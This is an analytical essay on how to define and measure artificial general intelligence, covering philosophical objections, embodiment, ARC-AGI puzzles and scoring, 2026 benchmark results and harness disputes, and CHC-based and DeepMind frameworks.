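In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for their behaviour. He argues that we do have another explanation for a language model's behaviour, because we know that it works by statistically predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. He would accept that a system had AGI only if this mechanism could not fully explain what it does. In a longer Italian essay, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he adds that a model's complexity makes its individual answers hard to trace but doesn't make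 the model mysterious in the way that a mind is.

Knowing what a system was trained to do doesn't tell us how it does it. A model trained to predict text, for example, may have to work out who committed the crime to predict the last line of a detective story. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that evolution also has simple objectives, such as survival and reproduction, yet it produced human minds. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise argue that people who call models "just next-token predictors" need to justify the word "just".

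Vannacci's standard would also imply that people are not intelligent if neuroscientists one day fully explained human behaviour in terms of brain cells, because we would then have a sufficient mechanism for that behaviour. We would presumably conclude instead that they had explained human intelligence.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, gives evidence that models and people can reach similar answers in different ways. In one study, models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same final classification. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This is a good reason to distrust tests that score only the final answer. But the difference was in behaviour, and the researchers found it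 through more careful testing, so it supports improving behavioural tests more than abandoning them.

### Whether the same doubts apply to other people

The best defence of the 2026 argument is that the sceptic's objection would apply to people too. Nobody observes another person's understanding directly, so if behaviour can't justify attributing intelligence to a machine, it is hard to see how it justifies attributing it to another person.

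Searle considered this reply in 1980 and thought it missed the point, because he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. His answer defends his claim about what understanding is, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular system understands.

Maudlin's more practical answer is that we judge our neighbours by more than their behaviour. We also know that they have brains like ours and grew up and went to school as we did. Each of us starts from our own case and extends it to creatures that seem to work in a similar way, so we can doubt machines without doubting other people.

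This does break the symmetry, but it leaves open which similarities matter. Maudlin says he would more readily credit intelligence to a silicon-based alien than to a language model, because the alien would presumably have evolved rather than been built by engineers. But a language model's abilities emerge from training, which is closer to evolution than "built" suggests. A better reason to trust the alien is that it never learned from human text, so imitation couldn't explain its answers. If that is what matters, tests on problems unlike anything in the model's training data would help settle the dispute.

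### Whether the authors need to say what intelligence is

The philosopher Edward Feser objects that the authors never say what intelligence is. They give examples of intelligent things and describe what those things can do, without saying what the examples have in common. A commenter on Leiter Reports quotes a passage in which the authors say they are not stipulating a definition and will instead work from real and imagined cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles".

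People often manage without a definition. Biologists study life without agreeing on one, and miners could recognise gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. But miners also mistook pyrite for gold because it had the same colour and shine. Comparing a new object with clear examples helps least when it shares some of their features and lacks others, as language models do. To conclude that language models have general intelligence, the authors have to decide that the missing features are inessential, which is difficult to defend without some account of what intelligence is.

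There may also be no such account. The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the authors' question may be yes in one sense and no in another. The commenter who quoted the authors' method thinks the category fails for unfamiliar cases. He imagines aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock, and people arguing over whether that is a game. Perhaps no further fact about the rock-staring would settle the argument. If general intelligence is like this, Feser's demand cannot be met, but the authors' conclusion is also partly a choice about how to use a word.

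*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) suggests asking instead which tasks a system can reliably perform. It criticises people who say current models are AGI for treating broad performance as evidence of agency, experience or human-like understanding. This criticism doesn't quite fit Chen and his co-authors, who deny that intelligence requires agency or a human way of thinking. But many people who read that AGI has arrived will assume it has these qualities.

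### Embodiment and the coffee test

Language models have no bodies, but according to the 2026 argument, requiring one for general intelligence would be an anthropocentric bias, an unfair preference for the human way of doing things. On this view, we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him any less intelligent.

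Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that the paper's own definition is anthropocentric. If AGI means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the radio alien might be intelligent but would not have AGI. It is inconsistent to compare machines with humans when this supports the paper's argument but call the comparison biased when it doesn't.

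They could answer Story's charge by saying either that controlling a body is not a cognitive task or that "almost all" leaves room for an exception. The first reply is awkward because Burnell and colleagues count control of a body among cognitive abilities. The second would require a limit on how many exceptions a system can have before it stops being general.

A more serious argument for embodiment is about learning. Will Conner, another Daily Nous commenter, says the point was always that general intelligence may require adapting to feedback from an environment, not that bodies are special in themselves. He adds that Hawking was an embodied human who acted on his own initiative, and so is a poor stand-in for a brain in a vat. Hawking also grew up able-bodied and was diagnosed with motor neurone disease at 21. His case shows that someone can keep their intelligence after losing most movement,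 but not whether a mind could develop without a body.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson have argued that a system without a body could not develop concepts as we do, because we build abstract concepts out of bodily experience. We say that prices rise and that a friend is warm, and on their view these phrases reflect how we learned to think about quantity and affection. A language model learns the phrases without lifting or touching anything. But if it reasons correctly about prices, this suggests that there is more than one way to acquire the concept. *Six misconceptions about large language models* does not treat the lack of a body as proof that a model merely manipulates symbols.

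Information missing from the text can still affect what a model does. Brian Leiter, the philosopher and law professor who runs Leiter Reports, says that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Policy or politics sometimes influences judges, but they give only legal reasons in their written opinions, so a model that learns from the opinions isn't trained on those other motives. Another commenter replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence, which seems right because law students have general intelligence too.

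Another contributor describes a simpler example from the statistician Gary Smith, who asked several models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal well but misplaced labels, such as putting "ear" on a foot. A commenter who works on computer vision thought this was probably an engineering problem, because developers had trained the vision and language parts separately and joined them later. He expected models to pass this test within one to three years. If he is right, the example is not evidence about what a system without a body can learn.

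The coffee test credited to Wozniak takes the opposite approach to the Nature comment. To make coffee in a stranger's house, a machine must find the kitchen, work out which appliance to use, find the coffee and a mug, and avoid spilling boiling water. Most adults could do this, but a language model on its own would fail, even if it had won olympiad medals.

Hawking would also have failed the test for most of his adult life, so passing it cannot be a requirement for general intelligence. Passing wouldn't be sufficient either, because a robot trained on thousands of kitchens might pass and be unable to do anything else. But the test does include finding your way around a real place that nobody has described to you, which the three tiers of evidence largely leave out.

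A modified test could separate this ability from physical skill. A person wearing a camera would enter the house and follow a language model's instructions exactly, without using their own judgment. If the coffee turned out fine, the model would have lacked only the physical ability to make it. If the model sent the person to look for milk in an implausible place, its problem would be cognitive, and the example of Hawking would not apply.

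## ARC-AGI: learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently

One way to rule out imitation is to test a system on problems that cannot have been in its training data. The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), a series of puzzles and games that people can solve without preparation. It measures how efficiently a system learns something new. An earlier mathematical definition of intelligence shows why ARC-AGI's designer thought measuring performance was not enough.

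### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, achieving goals in a wide range of environments, has a formal version. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they wrote it as:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

π is the agent, which can be any rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of noughts and crosses, which responds to actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total in any environment is at most 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in a given environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every extra bit. The sum over all environments, Υ (upsilon),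 is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, whose shortest programs were 3 bits and 10 bits long. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned full reward in the simpler environment and none in the other would score 0.125, while an agent that did the reverse would score about 0.001.

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the weights largely determine an agent's score, and an agent could perform very badly in every complicated environment while losing very little of it.

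Nobody can compute the measure exactly. To confirm that a 50-bit program is the shortest one for some environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which. The measure also adds up an agent's scores across infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", which means a calculation can approach the true value but never finish. They estimate it by running an agent in a random sample of simulated environments.

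### Skill that developers can buy

Any practical test must use a limited set of tasks, and developers can prepare a system for those. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, focuses on this problem. He argued that with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, a system can become highly skilled at almost any chosen task and still have little or no ability to generalise. A chess program may play well because its programmers supplied strategy or because it played millions of games against itself, but either might not help it play draughts.

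Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The *scope* is the range of tasks the measurement covers. Efficiency depends on the system's *priors* (what it knew before it started), its *experience* (what it encountered while learning) and the *generalisation difficulty* (how much the test situations differ from those it practised on). Roughly, a system rates higher when the generalisation is harder and when it needs fewer priors and less experience to manage it.

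Two programs might reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. If neither knew anything relevant beforehand, the first learned a thousand times more efficiently. But if its programmers had built in the strategy of a nearly identical game, the comparison would not show which program learns more efficiently. A fair test must control for prior knowledge, and Chollet proposed doing so by using tasks that require only knowledge all people share.

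*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) defends the emphasis on learning by observing that, in schools, adults call students gifted more often for learning fast than for being "walking encyclopedias". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself, but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

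### A worked puzzle

Chollet released the first version of ARC-AGI with his paper. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A language model receives the colours as numbers. In the invented puzzle below, 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow.

```
Example 1
0 3 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 3 0
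0 3 0 0 3 0   ->   0 3 4 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 3 0

Example 2
0 3 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 0 0 0   ->   0 3 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 3 0

Test
3 3 3 0 0 3 3 3 0
3 0 3 0 0 3 0 0 0
3 0 3 0 0 3 3 3 0
3 3 3 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The first example fits the rule "turn the middle two cells yellow", but the second does not, because its middle cells stay black when the green outline has a gap. The remaining natural rule is "fill any area that green completely encloses". In the test grid, the two black cells inside the left-hand shape become yellow, and the right-hand shape stays empty because it is open on one side.

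The solver needs the ideas of a shape and of inside and outside, but no vocabulary or school mathematics. Psychologists call such basic ideas *core knowledge*, which also includes simple physics and the recognition that some things pursue goals. Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorising earlier answers should not help.

### From still grids to games

Versions 1 and 2 both use still grids. Version 2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that require several steps of reasoning or the use of rules that depend on each other. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for version 3, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve a version 2 puzzle. The paper comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark.

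Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the objective, so the player has to work out by experiment how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, and they rejected any level that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 attempts.

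There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately different. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its own competition.

The launch announcement by ARC Prize (2026) contrasted humans at 100 per cent with leading AI systems at 0.26 per cent. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The human figure therefore means that every game can be solved by some people, though a typical person may not be able to solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but even if its estimate is too low, the 100 per cent figure doesn't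 measure a typical person's performance.

### Counting actions

Version 3 scores a system on how many actions it takes to finish each level. The baseline is roughly the median number among people who completed that level on their first attempt, so people who gave up don't affect it. The official scoring program, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it, divides the human number by the system's number and squares the result, up to a maximum of 115 per cent. (The equation printed in the technical paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent, but the paper's text also says 115.)

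If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 would score 1 per cent. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken penalises trial and error heavily. To save money, ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human median, long before it would reach 100 actions.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ 15, or about 47 per cent, although it finished four of the five levels. A further rule limits the score for a game to the weighted share of levels completed, so very efficient play on early levels can't make up for failing the last.

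The score does not account for time, money or computation. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each move, and only the move counts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. That is reasonable if the scarce resource is interaction with an unfamiliar world, where each experiment may be slow or dangerous. Measuring efficiency by other resources, such as money, gives a different ranking. The best run by GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model discussed below, cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

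### Scores from 2020 to November 2026

Version 1 remained unsolved for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models did little better until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to succeed by reasoning at length before answering. ARC Prize (2025) claimed that version 1 was the only benchmark to show exactly when AI moved beyond pure memorisation.

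Scores rose faster on version 2 than they had on version 1. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent on version 2, and a system the company Poetiq had built around a Google model scored 54 per cent. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5 per cent on version 1 and 95.8 per cent on version 2.

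Almost all of the progress on version 3 came within six months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models still scored below half a per cent. The September figures for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows selected results on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| 2026 | System | Harness | Score |
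|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.0% |

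The results page doesn't list the harness used for the newest scores. Its entry for GPT-6 is 99.95 per cent, which matches the run with the Provider Adapter, so the October and November scores may come from similar setups. If so, they are not comparable with the July scores. The newest scores still show that models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI can all now reach or nearly reach the maximum score in some configuration.

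With the Provider Adapter and its reasoning setting at maximum, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, described this in a statement on OpenAI's launch page as effectively human parity on the benchmark. Before the launch, ARC Prize staff had predicted that AI systems would keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. Instead, leading models generally played about as efficiently as people once they had worked out how a game functioned.

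### The two harnesses

Astra's two September scores come from the same model on the same games. The runs differed in what the software let the model keep from one move to the next.

With the Standard harness, the model sends its chosen action and any notes to be kept, and the harness discards the private reasoning behind the move. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning between moves and uses *compaction*, which summarises a long history to fit within the amount of text a model can handle at once. OpenAI designed these features for its own products.

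OpenAI had already complained about the official setup in July. Its staff examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found that the model had to work out the game again at every turn, because it could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. When the model could keep its earlier reasoning and use compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

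According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standardised setup without company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The article also describes a dispute over whether the foundation had run OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. Even a standardised setup can suit one company's models better than another's.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness and reasoning at maximum. On these games, keeping a memory of earlier work mattered more than reasoning more about each move. TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, because those figures come from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7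 against 7.8, which is still a large increase in two months.

The right score to use depends on what the criterion applies to. ARC Prize says a future AGI should be able to win under the Standard conditions, where deciding what to write down is part of the task. Note-taking is a real skill, and Astra showed some of it by inventing a compact shorthand for the state of a game, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". But the human testers did not forget their reasoning after every key press. If the aim is to compare a whole AI system with a person, the Provider Adapter seems fairer.

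Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the high score depends on proprietary software and heavy prompt optimisation. The dependence on proprietary software is a good reason not to rank companies by the score. The claim about prompt optimisation doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which manages memory and contains no advice about the games.

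Other harnesses do contain such advice. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while seeing only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. The people who wrote the harness presumably supplied much of the intelligence in the successful run.

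The foundation also concluded from that experiment that models can perceive the games well enough and fail for other reasons. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception, not planning, determines performance on version 3. People see a picture, whereas a model usually receives 4,096 numbers. Success on one game shows that this format isn't an obstacle in every game, but it could still be one in games where the important shapes are harder to pick out. Some of the early low scores may therefore have measured how well models read grids rather than how well they learn.

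### Replacing the benchmark

ARC Prize has released a harder version of its benchmark each time scores on the last one rose, which leaves it open to the charge of moving the goalposts. The timing partly answers this charge, because the foundation was already previewing version 3 in July 2025, months before any system had passed even 60 per cent on version 2.

ARC Prize also gives two reasons for making new versions. The first is that it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, which changes as AI improves. The second is overfitting, which occurs when a system does well because its training resembled the test too closely. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not anyone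 intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning used the right colours.

Some newer results also suggest that success on static puzzles doesn't carry over to the games in version 3. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on version 1 and 81.7 per cent on version 2, but only 2.55 per cent on version 3. Either the model did well on the first two versions largely because it had practised on similar puzzles, or the games require abilities that the puzzles don't. Both explanations support Aguilera Briones's objection that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

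ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch of version 3 that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After Astra's result it wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reason is that the games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, and so lack the open-endedness of the real world.

That position is consistent, but it means that even a perfect score can't show that a system has every ability people have. A low score can still show that it lacks one. Taken together, the versions of the benchmark do suggest that a system would qualify as generally intelligent once nobody could design new tasks that ordinary people can learn quickly and it can't. The next version may not fit this criterion. ARC Prize says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities and then uses them to improve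 itself further. Few people would do well on a test of open-ended innovation, and most can't recursively improve themselves at all. Such a benchmark could be useful, but failing it would no longer show that a system falls short of an ordinary person.

### The chess master and the speed of learning

The *Nature* comment uses the example of two chess masters, one who learned slowly and one who learned fast, to challenge the idea behind the ARC-AGI series that intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. The number of years each master took to learn makes no difference to how well they now play.

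This is true of their chess, but years are a poor measure of experience. Practising four hours a week for ten years and forty hours a week for one year both add up to 2,080 hours, so the slower player may have learned just as efficiently. Suppose instead that one player needed ten times as much practice, and that both must now learn shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, for a tournament in three months. With nothing else to go on, most people would bet on the faster learner. The chess example holds skill at one game fixed, so it can't show that learning speed is irrelevant to *general* intelligence, which includes handling unfamiliar games.

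The comment is right that slow learning doesn't cancel what a system has already learned. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes the same point by treating learning as a flow and existing ability as a stock. A trained system that has stopped learning has zero acquisition efficiency at that moment, "not zero intelligence". A retired judge who could no longer form new memories might still give excellent legal advice, but she would struggle in a job where the rules changed every month. A claim that a machine can do whatever people can do has to cover such jobs.

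The comment is also about a different period of learning from the one ARC-AGI-3 measures. It defends models against the charge that their original training was inefficient, while the benchmark counts only the actions a trained model takes to learn a new game. Astra learned most of the games in fewer actions than the human baseline, after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

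Chollet's definition would count any relevant part of a model's training as priors or experience, so the model would get less credit for learning quickly. ARC Prize tries to keep training from giving models an advantage by using games that require only core knowledge and keeping the test games private. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but outsiders still can't tell how many similar games its developers trained it on.

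## Scoring AI against the abilities of the human mind

A system could master the games in ARC-AGI and still forget its user's name by the next day. People can also reason well but have poor memories, so psychologists measure these abilities separately. Two teams have tried to assess AI this way. A team led by Dan Hendrycks has produced a score out of 100, and a team at Google DeepMind has published a plan for comparing AI systems with a large sample of adults.

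### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory classifies human mental abilities and is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on *factor analysis*, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, history, mental rotation and jigsaw puzzles. People with larger vocabularies tend to know more history, and people who are better at mental rotation tend to be quicker at jigsaws, but scores on the first pair of tests are only weakly related to scores on the second. The simplest explanation is that two abilities, stored knowledge and visual processing, account for the four scores.

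Over a century of studies of human mental abilities produced a hierarchy. Narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of digits, are at the bottom. These group into broad abilities, such as working memory. General intelligence is above them, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do somewhat better on the rest. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this hierarchical theory, openly or implicitly.

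### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC theory into a test for machines. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, and Gary Marcus, who has argued that reports of AGI's arrival are exaggerated. The paper defines AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. The test leaves out physical skill and specialised job knowledge because it is meant to measure the mind rather than its economic value.

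The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and divides each ability into smaller parts with their own standards. For example, a system can earn the two points for science by getting the top grade in two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American secondary-school pupils take for university credit. Induction, the ability to discover a hidden rule, is worth four points. The testers measure it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker chooses the shape that completes a pattern, given once as pictures and once in words. In each version, a system earns one point for reaching the 50th percentile among people and two points for reaching the 90th.

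The definition consists of task descriptions, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand and use better questions as they become available, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact test. But two careful graders may reach different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The table gives the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

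| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
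| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing. GPT-5 scored zero only on memory storage. It gained 30 points over GPT-4, with 17 in reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, 12 in handling images and sound (including two in working memory), and one in general knowledge.

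A system can have some of an ability and still score zero for it because it missed the standard. GPT-4 could solve some logic puzzles, but the standard for deduction is 86 per cent on a set of logic questions, roughly the human level. The four points for avoiding false statements require an error rate below 5 per cent on a set of factual questions, without internet access. A model that cut its error rate from 40 per cent to 6 per cent would still fail, so a system can improve considerably without raising its total score.

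The zero for memory storage reflects a more basic limitation. A model whose parameters no longer change after training has nowhere to keep new information once a session ends. To test memory storage, the testers give the system some information, such as a phone number or a short story, and then start a new session. After the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, they ask about that information with search tools switched off.

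In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models, so the figure of 57 per cent is for GPT-5, which several newer systems have overtaken. The ARC-AGI results would not change that figure much. The paper links ARC-AGI to two parts of on-the-spot reasoning, induction and adaptation, where GPT-5 missed three points. Even if a newer model's ARC-AGI scores showed that it had mastered both, adding those points to GPT-5's total would raise it only from 57 to 60. GPT-5 lost far more points on memory, speed and vision.

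### A pass mark of 100 per cent

The equal weights are open to criticism because it isn't clear why hearing should count as much as reasoning. Different weights also give quite different scores. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven abilities split the remaining 40 equally, GPT-5 would score 74. If memory storage counted for 20 and the other nine abilities split the remaining 80 equally, it would score 51.

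Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting is only one of many possible. They chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. Some conclusions don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights also don't affect which systems count as AGI, because that takes a score of 100 per cent, which a system can reach only by getting full marks on everything.

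Hardly any human would get full marks on everything. One of the memory tasks is to name 90 per cent of a set of 10 to 20 words two days after seeing them. Other tasks include solving competition geometry problems and generating short videos, which people can't do without equipment. In the paper, 100 per cent represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered every tested area, a much higher standard than "a well-educated adult" suggests. A system could outperform nearly every graduate across the whole range of tasks and still not count as AGI.

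A lower pass mark, such as 90, would be closer to the definition's wording. But the choice of weights would then affect which systems pass, and a system could make up for a serious gap with strengths elsewhere.

### Measures that penalise gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory storage and still be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison fits poorly with a total score, because strong abilities can compensate for weak ones in the total. But judging a system only by its lowest score would ignore everything else it can do.

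Some measures fall between these extremes. The *geometric mean* multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A milder measure averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which is lower than the ordinary average when the scores are uneven. The table applies both measures to the published scores and to the scores of two invented systems, with each ability scored as a percentage.

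| System | Ordinary average | Square-root measure | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 49 | 0 |
| Invented: 100 on nine abilities, 0 on memory storage | 90 | 81 | 0 |
| Invented: 90 on all ten abilities | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The geometric mean correctly separates the two invented systems, but it gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0. It is also very sensitive to small changes near zero. A system earns one of the memory storage points by applying a user's preferences, such as how to sign off emails, after a week's worth of other experience. If GPT-5 earned that point, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 49. The square-root measure is steadier, but 81 still seems high for a system that can't remember anything from the previous day.

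The paper recommends publishing the full profile of ten scores alongside the total, which better shows what a system can do. But someone still has to say which profiles qualify as AGI.

### DeepMind's levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, the framework that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, rates how well a system performs and separately labels it narrow or general. It doesn't divide the mind into abilities.

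| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

The chess computer Deep Blue is a virtuoso narrow AI. In 2023, the leading language models had reached only the emerging level of general AI, because they could attempt almost anything but did much of it no better than an unskilled person.

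Under the framework, assessors should judge what a system can do, not how it does it, and should count abilities that nobody has yet put to use. The tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life. Assessors should measure a system's progress in stages instead of against a single threshold, so that people can discuss it without agreeing on when AGI arrives. The framework rates autonomy separately, so a system can reach a high level while a person directs everything it does.

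Aguilera Briones thinks that having several levels makes it harder for critics to keep changing the standard for AGI, because they have to dispute a particular level and can't simply declare that the system isn't "real" AGI. But he notes that nobody has set a procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, so DeepMind, which builds some of the systems that the levels describe, could change either at its own discretion. He adds that this isn't evidence that the company has rated any system in its own favor.

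Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes generality as the ability to work effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks, and treats it as a matter of degree. Its scale runs from systems built for one specific task to systems that can move between different fields. Labeling systems only as narrow or general hides much of this range. An assistant that can handle medicine, law and accounting but nothing else is far broader than a chess program, but it would have to be grouped either with the chess program as narrow or with systems that can do much more as general.

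*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses DeepMind's levels but adds a column between narrow and general AI, for systems that are expert in some fields and have a broad range of weaker abilities. It places Med-Gemini, a medical version of Google's Gemini model, in this column. The original scheme's two labels, "narrow" and "general", are an oddly coarse measure of breadth, since breadth is what separates AGI from other AI. A defender of that scheme could reply that the labels are easy to remember and were never meant to be a measurement, which is reasonable for a rough classification.

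### Ten faculties and a human baseline

DeepMind's framework of March 2026 measures breadth in more detail. Three of its authors, Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, also worked on the levels. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties:

- *perception*, taking in sights, sounds and text
- *generation*, producing speech, text and actions
- *attention*, focusing on what matters
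- *learning*, gaining new knowledge and skills
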